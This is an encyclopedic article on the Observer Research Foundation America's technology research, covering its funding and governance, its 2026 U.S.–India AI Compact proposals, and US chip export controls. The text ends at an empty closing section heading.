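# Observer Research Foundation America on technology policy and AI governance

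## What ORF America is and who writes its technology research

The Observer Research Foundation America (ORF America) is a think tank in Washington that studies policy problems facing the United States, India and their partners. It opened in 2020 as an affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi institute founded in 1990. Its staff work on foreign policy, energy, economic development and technology. The technology program began with cybersecurity and has since turned towards artificial intelligence. It covers who makes the chips, where the data centers go, which countries may buy American systems, and what the United States and India could build together.

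Most of this work appears under individual bylines and gives the authors' own views. The closest thing to an institutional position is a February 2026 report of nonbinding proposals, the "U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact" (the Compact). ORF America produced it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that studies technological competition.

### Founding and control

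Dhruva Jaishankar, now ORF America's executive director, joined ORF in September 2019 to direct its U.S. initiative. ORF America incorporated in Washington on August 14, 2020. The Internal Revenue Service recognized it as a 501(c)(3) charity on November 6, and its first employees started in December. By the following September it had nine full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. Washington already had almost 400 think tanks by one count. Speaking at the opening of the new office, Jaishankar (2022) justified adding another by saying that India and the United States needed to understand each other's policies better, and he called the institution an "ideas bridge" between them.

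ORF America describes itself as "independent, non-partisan, and nonprofit" and as an overseas affiliate of ORF. The two organizations signed a license in May 2021 covering ORF's post-2019 intellectual property, and Jaishankar also serves as ORF's vice president for the Americas, according to his ORF America profile page, *Dhruva Jaishankar*.

The board has become more closely tied to ORF in New Delhi. In 2021, three of its seven members came from ORF or its main corporate backer, the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries: Sunjoy Joshi, ORF's chairman; Samir Saran, ORF's president; and Mathew Oommen, president of Reliance's telecommunications arm, Jio. The other four were outsiders, including the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt and Jane Holl Lute, a former US deputy secretary of homeland security. By 2025, according to ORF America's *Board of Directors*, only Joshi, Saran and Oommen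 had a vote. Bildt and Lute had moved to an advisory council, and Jaishankar was a non-voting board member.

ORF America counted all three voting directors as independent on its tax return for early 2025, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces. The form's test of independence concerns pay and business dealings with the organization, so a donor's executive can pass it. ORF America's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and staff to make a declaration every year, and anyone with a conflict to stay out of the discussion and the vote. This offers limited protection on a board of three, because if a question touched ORF's interests and both ORF officers stood aside, the president of Reliance Jio would decide it alone.

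### Who pays

ORF America is a small organization that grew quickly in 2024. The figures below come from its 2021 and 2022 annual reports, 2023 tax data in InfluenceWatch's profile *Observer Research Foundation America*, and its 2024 tax return on Siviq.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.48 million | $1.30 million |
| 2022 | $2.24 million | $2.25 million |
| 2023 | $2.55 million | $2.99 million |
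| 2024 | $4.30 million | $2.83 million |

ORF America reported 23 employees on the early-2025 return. Its net assets were $2.26 million at the end of March 2025, but donors had restricted $2.32 million to particular purposes or periods, so the unrestricted balance was slightly below zero. That left it little money of its own for research that no funder had requested.

Companies supplied 47% of ORF America's funding in 2021 and 48% in 2022. Its *Annual Report 2022* lists every donor of $10,000 or more by donation range, and the only companies listed belong to Reliance. They are RIL USA, which gave at least $500,000, and two Dubai-registered subsidiaries. Reliance therefore provided close to half of the 2022 funding, or about $1.1 million. In 2021 Microsoft and the consultancy The Asia Group also contributed, but even if both gave the maximum in their ranges, RIL USA gave at least about $800,000,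 or about a third of the total.

The rest came from foundations and governments. The Dutch foreign ministry gave between $300,000 and $499,999 in 2022 and a similar sum in 2021, when it was a partner in ORF America's cyber dialogues. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, awarded $315,000 under its cyber program in September 2022 for 16 months of general operating support (Hewlett Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation America*, 2022). In November 2023 it awarded another $200,000 for a project on energy and climate (Hewlett Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation America*, 2023).

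InfluenceWatch also names the Gates and MacArthur foundations as funders of ORF America, citing their 2022 tax filings. It appears to have confused ORF America with the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi. Neither foundation is on ORF America's donor list for 2022, and the grants on the foundations' websites went to the New Delhi organization. The Gates Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2024) records $2 million over two years for work on health, climate adaptation, women's leadership and digital public infrastructure. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* lists $500,000 in 2024 and $50,000 in 2026, the latter for a policy brief on AI and inclusion.

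ORF America refuses anonymous gifts, promises to disclose all its donors and has an outside audit every year. Its disclosures allow readers to work out Reliance's share of the funding.

### ORF, Reliance and the Indian government

*Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a profile of ORF in the Indian long-form magazine *The Caravan*, traces ORF's connection with Reliance to the late 1980s. Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanted a newspaper to answer hostile coverage in the *Indian Express*. His son-in-law bought a business weekly, which became the *Observer of Business and Politics* in December 1989. In an interview cited in the profile, Ambani called the government of India the most important part of a company's environment and added, "Selling the idea is the most important thing."

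Reliance Industries still funds ORF, as does the Indian government. In the quarter just before or just after January–March 2023, ORF declared 25 million rupees (about $300,000) in core funding from Reliance and 18.3 million rupees (about $220,000) in project funding from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The ministry and ORF jointly host and fund the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual foreign policy conference in New Delhi. *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?*, a 2023 article by the German broadcaster DW, described ORF as close to India's foreign policy apparatus and contrasted its comfortable position with that of the Centre for Policy Research, whose foreign funding license the government had suspended. The article also identified Dhruva Jaishankar as the son of India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar.

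ORF America calls its Indian affiliate a "non-government think tank", and MacArthur describes ORF as independent and nonpartisan in its grant record. Alok Bansal, a director of the India Foundation, a think tank with its own links to the ruling party, also defended ORF. He told DW that if ORF looked like the government's favorite, "it has been every government's favorite". His defense answers a charge of party loyalty, but not one of closeness to whoever holds office.

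None of this shows that a donor or an official has shaped a particular publication. The journalist Urvashi Sarkar observes more broadly, in *Think tanks in India and the United States*, that Delhi's foreign policy think tanks usually endorse stronger ties with the United States, and that the same Indian businesses fund think tanks in both countries. ORF America's technology authors also start from the premise that closer US–India cooperation is desirable. Reliance sells telecommunications services in India, and 5G was among the program's first subjects. A recommendation for more American technology or investment in India may be sound, but the institution's largest known donor stands to gain from some versions of it.

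### From cyber norms to AI

ORF America published 43 items in 2022, of which 11 were original reports, and held 29 events. Background papers go through peer review, and the series has reached number 40. Special reports are longer studies, while edited volumes collect short chapters. One volume, which Andreas Kuehn edited with Anulekha Nandi of ORF, has 16 contributors. Most of the writing on AI consists of argumentative commentaries that run a page or two and seldom present new data. The program also runs dialogues with officials and experts, and a U.S.-India AI Fellowship.

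ORF America's technology research began with cybersecurity. In 2021 and 2022 the staff organized the Global Cyber Policy Dialogues, regional meetings on rules for how states behave online and on poorer countries' ability to defend their networks, with local partners in Chile, South Africa, Jordan, Singapore and North Macedonia. Abagail Lawson's special report *Cyber Stability in the Developing World* (2022) was part of the same effort. Jaishankar said at the April 2022 opening that ORF America hoped to add research on 5G and semiconductors.

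The cyber work is now called the Cyberspace Cooperation Initiative. In March 2024 the initiative made a submission to the United Nations working group on the security of information technology. The initiative probably descends from the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank. Kuehn and the program manager Anneleen Roggeman both previously worked there, according to ORF America's *Who We Are*, and the institute gave ORF America between $300,000 and $499,999 in 2021. This evidence is circumstantial, since staff and money can move without the program. ORF in New Delhi had a separate Cyber Initiative, for which the Hewlett Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2020) records a $150,000 grant.

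AI was a minor subject at first, although the second background paper, Michael Depp's *Rethinking the Artificial Intelligence Race* (February 2021), was about it. It has since become the main subject. The mission statement on ORF America's *Technology Policy* program page still refers to cyber norms, 5G and semiconductors, but the recent entries below it cover AI infrastructure, AI and energy, city governments' purchases of AI, and access to American models.

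Much of this newer work depends on the idea of an AI stack, the layers that an AI service needs: energy, chips, data centers, networks, models and applications. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a tax form, the chatbot is the application. It uses a model that runs on chips in a data center, which draws power from a grid and reaches the user through a network. A country may be strong in one layer and dependent on other countries in another. India, for example, has many chip designers but buys its advanced AI chips abroad.

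Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. It comes mainly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Kuehn has argued that the contest in AI now depends more on who can fund, power and expand this infrastructure than on who has the best model. Kuehn and Tara Chawla caution that capacity in operation matters more than announced spending, which is a poor guide to it. The caution applies to India, where Google announced a $15 billion AI data hub in October 2025 and Microsoft committed $17.5 billion over four years that December.

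Indian policy can contribute digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared digital systems on which both government and private firms can build services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, which gives residents a digital identity; UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts; and DigiLocker, which holds official documents. An AI service for farmers or patients could use these systems to identify users, take payments or check certificates instead of building those functions itself.

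### The authors

A handful of people write most of the work on AI and chips. Kuehn, a senior fellow and formerly a cybersecurity fellow at Stanford University, covers semiconductor supply chains, AI infrastructure and technology alliances. Jeffrey D. Bean joined as editor in 2022 and has become the program's most frequent commentator. He covers export controls, critical minerals, cyber diplomacy and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Jaishankar's background is in foreign policy, with earlier posts at the Brookings Institution and the German Marshall Fund, and he treats AI as one part of the relationship between the two governments.

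Katherine Salinas writes about domestic regulation, including the attempted TikTok ban and ways to give users more control over social media without violating the First Amendment. Sarah Box, a visiting fellow from New Zealand, contributed a background paper on digital policy. Rohan Sharma, an outside contributor, asks how Washington and New Delhi could carry out their existing AI commitments.

Their work is easy to confuse with that of the sister institutions. ORF has affiliates in North America and the Middle East, and ORF America's website republishes some ORF articles. Special Reports 257 and 297, both on the US AI Action Plan, come from ORF and ORF Middle East. ORF America's own work on the plan includes Bean's commentary on what it means for American allies and partners.

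### The diplomatic background, 2023–2026

These authors write for the U.S. and Indian governments, whose relations changed sharply while they were writing. The chronology in Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* begins in 2023, when the Biden administration and India launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technologies (iCET). The two countries' national security advisers led its reviews, and AI was one of many fields it covered, along with jet engines, space, telecommunications and chips.

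On February 13, 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi replaced iCET with TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Carnegie India treats this as largely a name change. On AI, TRUST added a promise to draw up a roadmap with private industry by the end of the year for speeding up AI infrastructure. The two leaders also launched an umbrella program for defense, trade and technology under the acronym COMPACT. This intergovernmental program is unrelated to the think tanks' Compact of a year later.

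The United States then imposed a 25% tariff on Indian goods in late July 2025, and on August 6 Trump ordered a further 25% over India's purchases of Russian oil, which brought the rate on most goods to 50%. Jaishankar wrote that relations had gone "from stable and promising to tense and turbulent" within a few months. Trade talks resumed in September.

The United States and India announced an interim trade framework on February 6, 2026. It lowered tariffs on American industrial and farm goods, and India agreed to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. The two countries also agreed to expand trade in GPUs and data center technology. India hosted the AI Impact Summit later that month and, on February 20, joined Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led grouping on AI supply chains. The Compact appeared the same month, after the trade deal but before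 the two governments had settled how they would work together on AI hardware.

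## The proposal for a joint US–India AI program

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and ORF America wrote the Compact to give the American and Indian governments a joint AI program. Under its 18 recommendations, the two governments would choose AI applications to develop together, help finance data centers, train workers to common standards and sell the resulting systems to other countries.

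### The argument

The case for doing this jointly has four premises:

1. A country leads in AI when others adopt its systems, as well as when it builds the best models.
2. The United States has the strongest frontier research, chip design and models, and the capital to develop them further.
3. India has engineers, data, a large and growing market, and experience of running digital services for a whole population.
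4. Each country can supply what the other lacks, so together they can offer the world a better AI stack than either could alone, and keep Chinese suppliers from dominating the market.

The proposal gives no evidence for most of its claims. Its PDF has three footnotes. Two list examples, and the other cites a 2023 opinion article by the presidents of ORF and SCSP.

Other sources document both American strength and India's engineering talent. Kuehn and Chawla, in *Behind the Billions*, put nearly half of the world's data center capacity in the United States. They list 2026 capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaling at least $720 billion, much of it for AI and cloud computing. In a chapter for Kuehn and Nandi's *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (2025), Megha Shrivastava counts more than 120,000 AI specialists in India. India's data is a more doubtful asset. The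 country's 1.4 billion people produce a great deal of it, but developers need data they can lawfully obtain, and the first step in the Compact's own data-sharing proposal (D2) is for the governments to remove legal barriers.

The premise about adoption matters most, because without it the United States would have less reason to need India. Kuehn (2026), in *Why Technology Alliances Matter*, defends it at greater length. He measures leadership by AI diffusion, the spread of a country's AI technology and its use across firms and countries, and notes that Chinese companies now sell models close to the American ones at lower prices. If the models are that similar, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia may well choose by price, credit and speed of delivery. Kuehn calls the effect on third countries Washington's "wager", which seems right, because neither he nor the Compact examines how any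 such government has chosen or whether an Indian partner would have changed the decision.

The fourth premise leaves out a disagreement over how much India should rely on American technology. After the drafters' meetings in New Delhi, SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment* advised India to complement American AI infrastructure instead of replicating it, but India is also trying to build its own. Sharma, in *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, warns that any joint project must reconcile reliance on American technology with New Delhi's wish to reduce that reliance over time. As India reduces it, the two countries' strengths will complement each other less.

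### Who took part

SCSP and ORF America developed the recommendations through a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials and non-officials meet outside formal negotiations. ORF America (2025) counted over 60 participants at the first session, in Washington in June 2025. The second was in New Delhi that November, as an official preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit. The Compact credits "over 120 experts" across four days, while SCSP's web page for it gives more than 150 leaders, and neither source explains the difference.

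According to SCSP, the visitors to New Delhi heard on arrival that "a degree of trust had been broken" and that the tariff dispute had raised doubts about Washington's reliability. The Compact does not mention tariffs. Participants also pushed for looser export controls, but the Compact proposes a website (D5) to explain the American rules rather than a general relaxation of them.

Kenneth Juster, a former US ambassador to India now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Mathew Oommen, group chief executive of Jio Platforms, chaired the dialogue. Oommen also holds one of the three votes on ORF America's board, and Jio belongs to Reliance, ORF America's largest known donor. Of the 13 outside contributors the drafters name, 11 work for law firms, a trade association or businesses, including AMD, Microsoft Research India, Tata Consultancy Services and Mahindra. The other two are a US embassy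 official and a member of the Indian summit's secretariat. The drafters say they also consulted academics and civil society, but none of the 13 comes from a university or an advocacy group.

Companies' advice is useful because they know which permits take longest and which skills they cannot hire, but it has also shaped whose problems the plan addresses. Businesses would join or advise the work under 11 of the 18 recommendations, and civil society under two (D1 and D2). The governments would offer companies faster permits, cheaper finance, new customers and clearer rules, and would ask for few commitments in return, such as a minimum level of investment or a share of computing capacity for Indian researchers. The industry's support is therefore weak evidence that the recommendations would benefit the public, though they may still be right.

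### The four pillars

| Pillar | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Applications | A1 AI Coalition; A2 cybersecurity; A3 digital public infrastructure; A4 defense |
| Infrastructure | B1 full-stack export program; B2 semiconductor policy; B3 joint financing; B4 single-window permits; B5 refurbished GPUs |
| Talent | C1 labor-market forecasts; C2 certification; C3 training and apprenticeships; C4 research accelerator |
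| Policy | D1 standards council; D2 data sharing; D3 intellectual property; D4 public information campaign; D5 compliance portal |

Most entries specify which agencies should act. None has a budget or a completion date.

The AI Coalition (A1), chaired by the US commerce secretary and India's minister of electronics and information technology, would bring together officials, technology companies and national laboratories. Its members would choose civilian applications and ones with both civilian and military uses, such as weather forecasting, diagnosis in rural clinics and maritime surveillance. They would test these in joint pilots, promote their adoption at home and then market them abroad, particularly in the Global South. The goal is for India to become "the world's largest proving ground" for AI. The proposal does not discuss who would pay for the pilots, or who would compensate a patient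 or farmer if one went wrong.

The cybersecurity proposal (A2) is more specific. The US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would agree with CERT-In, India's emergency response team for computer attacks, on how to report AI-related incidents and share warnings. In a pilot, the two sides would exchange technical signs of an attack and tested countermeasures in real time. For example, if analysts in Mumbai identified a new AI-written virus, American networks could start blocking it before it reached them. SCSP reports that participants in New Delhi strongly favored joint incident reporting, as long as it protected commercial interests and did not bind one side more than the other. The Compact would build on both civilian channels and those between the two militaries' cyber commands, so the governments would have to decide which company data military users may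 receive.

Under A4, AI would join the agenda of the two countries' regular defense talks. Their military innovation offices would set joint challenges for developers, and commanders would test AI in existing exercises such as Malabar and Yudh Abhyas. The tests would cover command and control, surveillance, targeting and electronic warfare. A4 calls for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but proposes no rule on when a person must approve a target. Elie Alhajjar, one of the fellows in Kuehn and Nandi's volume, expects India to hesitate over fully integrated weapons systems if it fears becoming too dependent on the United States.

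**Infrastructure.** The full-stack program (B1) would identify American and Indian products that the two countries could export together, from data centers and cloud services to models. A health ministry in a third country might then get, in one package, American chips and models, installation and support from an Indian company, and a loan to pay for them. ISAS (2026), a South Asia institute in Singapore, notes that Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to promote exports of the American AI stack. B1 would add Indian suppliers and joint financing to this effort, but the proposal does not specify which layers India would supply.

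The proposal names the US International Development Finance Corporation, the two countries' export-import banks and India's National Investment and Infrastructure Fund for the financing (B3). These bodies would first study where private money falls short, then lend alongside private investors or take on some of their risk. A developer whose bank considered a data center too risky might get the loan if a public lender agreed to absorb part of any loss. The study is essential because, without it, companies with ample cash would collect public support for projects they already planned to build.

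The single window (B4) would let a developer apply for land, water, power and construction permits through Invest India (the national investment promotion agency) and the federal department responsible for industry. Trusted American partners would get a fast track. Much of the delay arises in state governments, which control most decisions about land and water, so a federal office could forward applications quickly and still wait months for answers. The proposal calls for consulting the states but includes no incentive for them to move faster. It also makes no provision for residents who object to a data center's use of local water or power.

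**Talent.** The US Labor Department and India's education ministry would publish an annual forecast of the AI skills that employers need (C1). A joint consortium would then write standards for the skills in short supply, and an independent body in each country would certify workers against them (C2). Universities, community colleges and companies would run training hubs with routes into jobs (C3). The White House science office and its Indian counterpart would set up an accelerator for researchers (C4), modeled on the BIRD Foundation, which funds joint projects between American and Israeli companies.

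Certification under the proposal is meant to help Indian workers move to the United States, and the proposal mentions "linking certification to visa programs". But it assigns the work to the Labor Department, the National Science Foundation and India's electronics ministry, and leaves out the State Department and Homeland Security, which together control visas. Without those two agencies, a certificate might impress an employer without improving a worker's chances of getting a visa.

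### Opening India's digital public infrastructure

Under Recommendation A3, the Digital India Corporation, a government body, would build a portal through which American companies could connect their products to India's DPI. The corporation would work with the Unique Identification Authority, which runs Aadhaar; the National Payments Corporation, which runs UPI; and the electronics ministry, which is responsible for DigiLocker. Companies would connect through open application programming interfaces, standard channels that let one program request data or functions from another.

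The program's stated purpose varies within the paper. The executive summary covers "data security solutions", the recommendation adds AI, and the justification promises growth for American financial technology, identity management and AI companies. A portal for security tools would be a much smaller concession than general commercial access to the identity and payment systems that most Indians use.

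Suppose an American company offered to screen UPI payments for fraud. When a customer sent money, the payments system would pass details to the company's model, and the bank would release or hold the payment based on the model's risk score. The model would probably need the amount, the time, the device and the past activity on both accounts to be accurate. Indian users might lose less money to fraud, and India would have a safer system to offer other countries. The American company would gain access to platforms that, by Sharma's account, serve over a billion people. Indian companies would not get equivalent access to American identity or payment systems.

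To address security, the proposal calls for zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network, and for compliance with both countries' cybersecurity standards. These measures limit the damage an intruder can do, but they can't remove the risk that a flaw in one supplier's software would expose many banks at once.

The proposal barely covers privacy and control. It does not limit which records a company may see, how long it may keep them or whether it may train models on them. It also does not specify who compensates a shopkeeper whose payments the model wrongly blocks, or what happens if the supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt or has to stop service under an American government order. Indian agencies could reduce these risks by running the models on servers they control, banning reuse of the data and keeping a domestic backup. These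 conditions would make the market less attractive to some American companies, a trade-off the proposal should have addressed.

### Earlier proposals from the AI fellows

Five months before the Compact, ORF America and ORF published the work of their first US–India AI fellows. The fellowship began in 2024 with 20 early- and mid-career professionals, 10 from each country. Several proposals in Kuehn and Nandi's volume are more precise than the Compact's.

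Alhajjar wanted a standing technology council of senior officials from both countries. It would meet twice a year, clear bottlenecks, set targets and publish an annual report with figures such as the number of joint projects started. He also proposed a joint research fund of $50 million to $100 million, and either a higher cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers or a new visa for people working on bilateral projects.

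Resham Sethi pointed out that successive US–India technology initiatives had left out health and called for a joint task force under the two health ministries. Regulators would let developers test AI tools in both countries under supervision, and governments could then take the successful ones to poorer countries. The Compact lists rural diagnosis as a possible application but gives neither health ministry a role.

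Alhajjar's chapter also proposes a single window for joint projects and a task force on AI standards, both close to recommendations in the Compact. Kuehn co-edited the volume and helped write the Compact, and some fellows attended the June 2025 dialogue, so the ideas may have reached the Compact through them, though both proposals are common in this field. The Compact does not include Alhajjar's proposed annual public report, which would let outsiders check whether anything had been done.

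### Private capital and government staff

In *Who Builds, Wins*, Kuehn (2026) has since raised a difficulty for any government-led program. "Governments do not build data centres," he writes. Technology companies build them and investors decide where the money goes, so he wants governments to design their cooperation around how capital markets work.

Recent investment in India supports Kuehn's argument. He cites a $3 billion commitment by Microsoft, but the company has since pledged $17.5 billion, a figure he used in March. By May 2026, American companies' investment in Indian AI data centers had passed $65 billion, according to ORF America's *The U.S.-India AI and Emerging Technology Forum* (2026). Google and Microsoft announced their largest commitments in late 2025, before the Compact existed and while most Indian goods faced a 50% American tariff. Evidently they did not need a binational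 program or good relations between the two governments to invest in India.

Working capacity, which Kuehn and Chawla treat as the real measure, is harder to deliver than announcements. It depends on land, power and network connections, over which governments have a great deal of influence. India's 2026 budget, for example, gave foreign investors in data centers a 21-year tax holiday. By Kuehn's reasoning, the single window is the most useful infrastructure proposal because it would address delays that investors cannot resolve themselves. The case for joint financing is weaker, at least for the largest companies, but it could matter more for smaller Indian operators and for projects in poorer countries.

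Sharma is more concerned with what happens after leaders sign an agreement. He proposes an AI Standards Council, staffed by both governments, to work on common tests and certificates. The Compact contains a similar council (D1) but no joint staff. Sharma's council would cover only standards, so it could not run the export program or the defense work. His reasoning applies to them too, because a coalition chaired by two cabinet members will meet rarely and will need staff to do the work between meetings.

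iCET, the earlier technology initiative, shows the cost of relying on senior attention. The two national security councils ran it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited this "elastic arrangement" with unusual agility. When relations soured in 2025, by which time TRUST had replaced it, the technology agenda "came to an abrupt halt" at the political level, as Kuehn puts it. Permanent staff could not have settled a tariff dispute, but they might have kept technical projects going until the leaders did.

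### What the governments have adopted

The two governments issued their own statement on AI, the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership, in New Delhi in February 2026. The text, reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), consists of intentions, though NDTV's *India US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* called it "sweeping". The governments promise regulation that favors innovation. They also plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips, and to encourage joint research, access to AI processors and investment in data centers.

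These aims overlap with the Compact's infrastructure and talent pillars, but the statement does not set up the proposed AI Coalition, DPI portal, joint financing program or single window, and it has no budget or deadline. It mentions "COMPACT", but this is the governments' own program of February 2025. Much of the language was not specific to India. A later *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats several passages almost word for word. By June 2026, 35 countries had signed the joint statement on AI opportunity, according to an American official quoted in the South Asian Herald (2026).

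That official, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, announced more concrete measures at the Pax Silica summit in Washington the same month. The United States would spend $50 million on PaxPass, a system for verifying cargo and assessing risk in the AI supply chain, and start a workforce program called the Foundry School with Stanford University, the news agency ANI reported in *US-India AI Partnership* (2026). The school has the same broad aim as the Compact's training network (C3), though it came out of a multilateral summit rather than a binational program. PaxPass matches none of the 18 recommendations. By November, India had also signed the San Francisco Declaration, another US-led initiative to protect AI supply chains, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

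The official remarks that most closely echoed the export program came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in September 2026. He said that the United States and India were trying "to build that AI stack together", as reported in Prokerala's *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick* (2026). He said other countries could develop national champions in parts of the stack, but "the frontier models are clearly American models". This division of labor is clearer than any in the Compact, and it leaves India dependent on American companies for the most advanced models.

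It is hard to tell how much the think tanks contributed to any of this. They had access to officials, and Sharma writes that US–India working groups now use the Compact as a reference point, though he does not identify the groups. Washington's AI export program and TRUST both predate the Compact, and other organizations claim credit for the same diplomacy. Atul Keshap (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce traces TRUST to talks the Chamber hosted in 2023.

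## Semiconductors, export controls and access to American AI

ORF America's authors want chip production spread among more of America's partners, with the United States keeping its lead in the most advanced technology. India would design and package chips, and manufacture chips using older processes. The authors also want India to run its AI on American chips and models. That depends on whether Washington will supply them, and its policy on this changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

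### India's place in the chip supply chain

Engineers design a chip, a fabrication plant (a fab) prints its circuits onto silicon wafers, and another plant packages and tests the chips. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node. AI chips need the newest nodes, while chips for cars and household electronics mostly use older, "legacy" ones.

In recommendation B2 of the Compact, SCSP and ORF America propose that the US Commerce Department, India's electronics ministry and the India Semiconductor Mission coordinate their policies. The United States would keep its lead in advanced design and chipmaking equipment, while India would expand in legacy fabrication, packaging, testing and materials. The two governments would improve access to equipment and specialized gases, encourage companies to develop new chip technology together, and agree on a plan to remove obstacles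 to American investment. India would also have to improve its rules on foreign investment and export control.

*Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Shivakumar, Tomoshige and Bean, 2026) puts more weight on design, where India is already strong. It argues that the concentration of chip production in a few places gives India an opening, but poor infrastructure, complex regulation and workforce constraints will limit how fast India can take advantage of it.

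India has made progress without the coordination B2 calls for. By March 2026 it had approved ten semiconductor projects, and the American company Micron had started commercial production at an assembly plant in Gujarat, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *India's Semiconductor Moment*. Tata and its Taiwanese partner PSMC are building a large chip fabrication plant in the same state.

It is less clear why American companies would invest more. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2026 that India is pursuing legacy nodes to supply its own car, aerospace and electronics industries, while American investors have more to gain from advanced nodes, where India has no competitive presence. The division of labor in B2 keeps the two countries from competing, but it also steers India away from the most attractive part of the market. Design is a better starting point for collaboration because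 both countries are good at it and there are fewer barriers than in manufacturing.

Packaging may be another. AI processors need to exchange data with memory very quickly, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor on a connecting layer called an interposer. In *Build, Not Buy*, an article for Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) notes that a fab can make interposers with a 65-nanometer process, an old technology well within India's reach. He adds that American export controls mostly apply to other parts of the industry, such as advanced chips, manufacturing equipment and design software. That has been less true since November 2026, when a new American rule tightened checks on packaging and testing companies that handle advanced chips from designers Washington has not approved.

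### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips went. It sorted countries into three tiers, which Bean, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, describes as follows:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most close US allies and partners | Unlimited |
| 2 | India, Singapore, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others | Limited quantities |
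| 3 | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Barred, as under earlier controls |

A Tier 2 country could reach higher limits only if its government gave Washington formal assurances. Bhandari doubts that India had the diplomatic and regulatory capacity to do this quickly.

Bean thought the rule too broad, too rigid and hard to enforce. He argued that the Biden administration had consulted too little and misjudged the market, and that the limits would cost American companies sales and might push partners towards Chinese systems. He also argued that the limits contradicted the promise Trump and Modi made in February 2025 to speed up AI infrastructure in India. This is his most convincing point. The warning about Chinese systems was plausible, but nobody could test it because the Trump administration dropped the rule before its main provisions applied.

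Bean wrote in 2025 that the Commerce Department had "formally rescinded" the Diffusion Rule, but the department had only announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The department did not formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule until November 19, 2026.

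Bean also wrote that repeal would leave open the problem of negotiating and enforcing a separate deal with each country. The United Arab Emirates alone had made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia GPUs a year through 2027, and American officials would have to keep Chinese companies from getting access to them.

A later article, from 2026, in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, supports this concern. It describes a system of case-by-case decisions with no published criteria. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licenses, had lost a fifth of its employees in a year, and approvals that once took weeks were taking months.

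The other problem was cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could legally rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data center. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

### American chip policy now

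The November 2026 rule addresses the rental problem. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

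The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS believes buyers there may pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt, subject to reporting. India is not on the list. The Diffusion Rule was clumsy, as its critics said, but the new list suggests it was reasonable to worry about chips leaking through friendly countries.

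Washington has meanwhile made it easier for China to buy some of the same technology directly. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports a House committee's finding that by November the administration had cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese technology companies despite Pentagon concerns.

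A large Chinese company may therefore get a license to buy H200s while its cloud provider abroad needs a license to serve it. Such a policy gives American officials wide discretion and other governments little basis for planning. India has escaped the new country restrictions, but its treatment has shifted before. Washington put it in Tier 2 in January 2025, and a month later India was told to expect faster access.

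### Pax Silica

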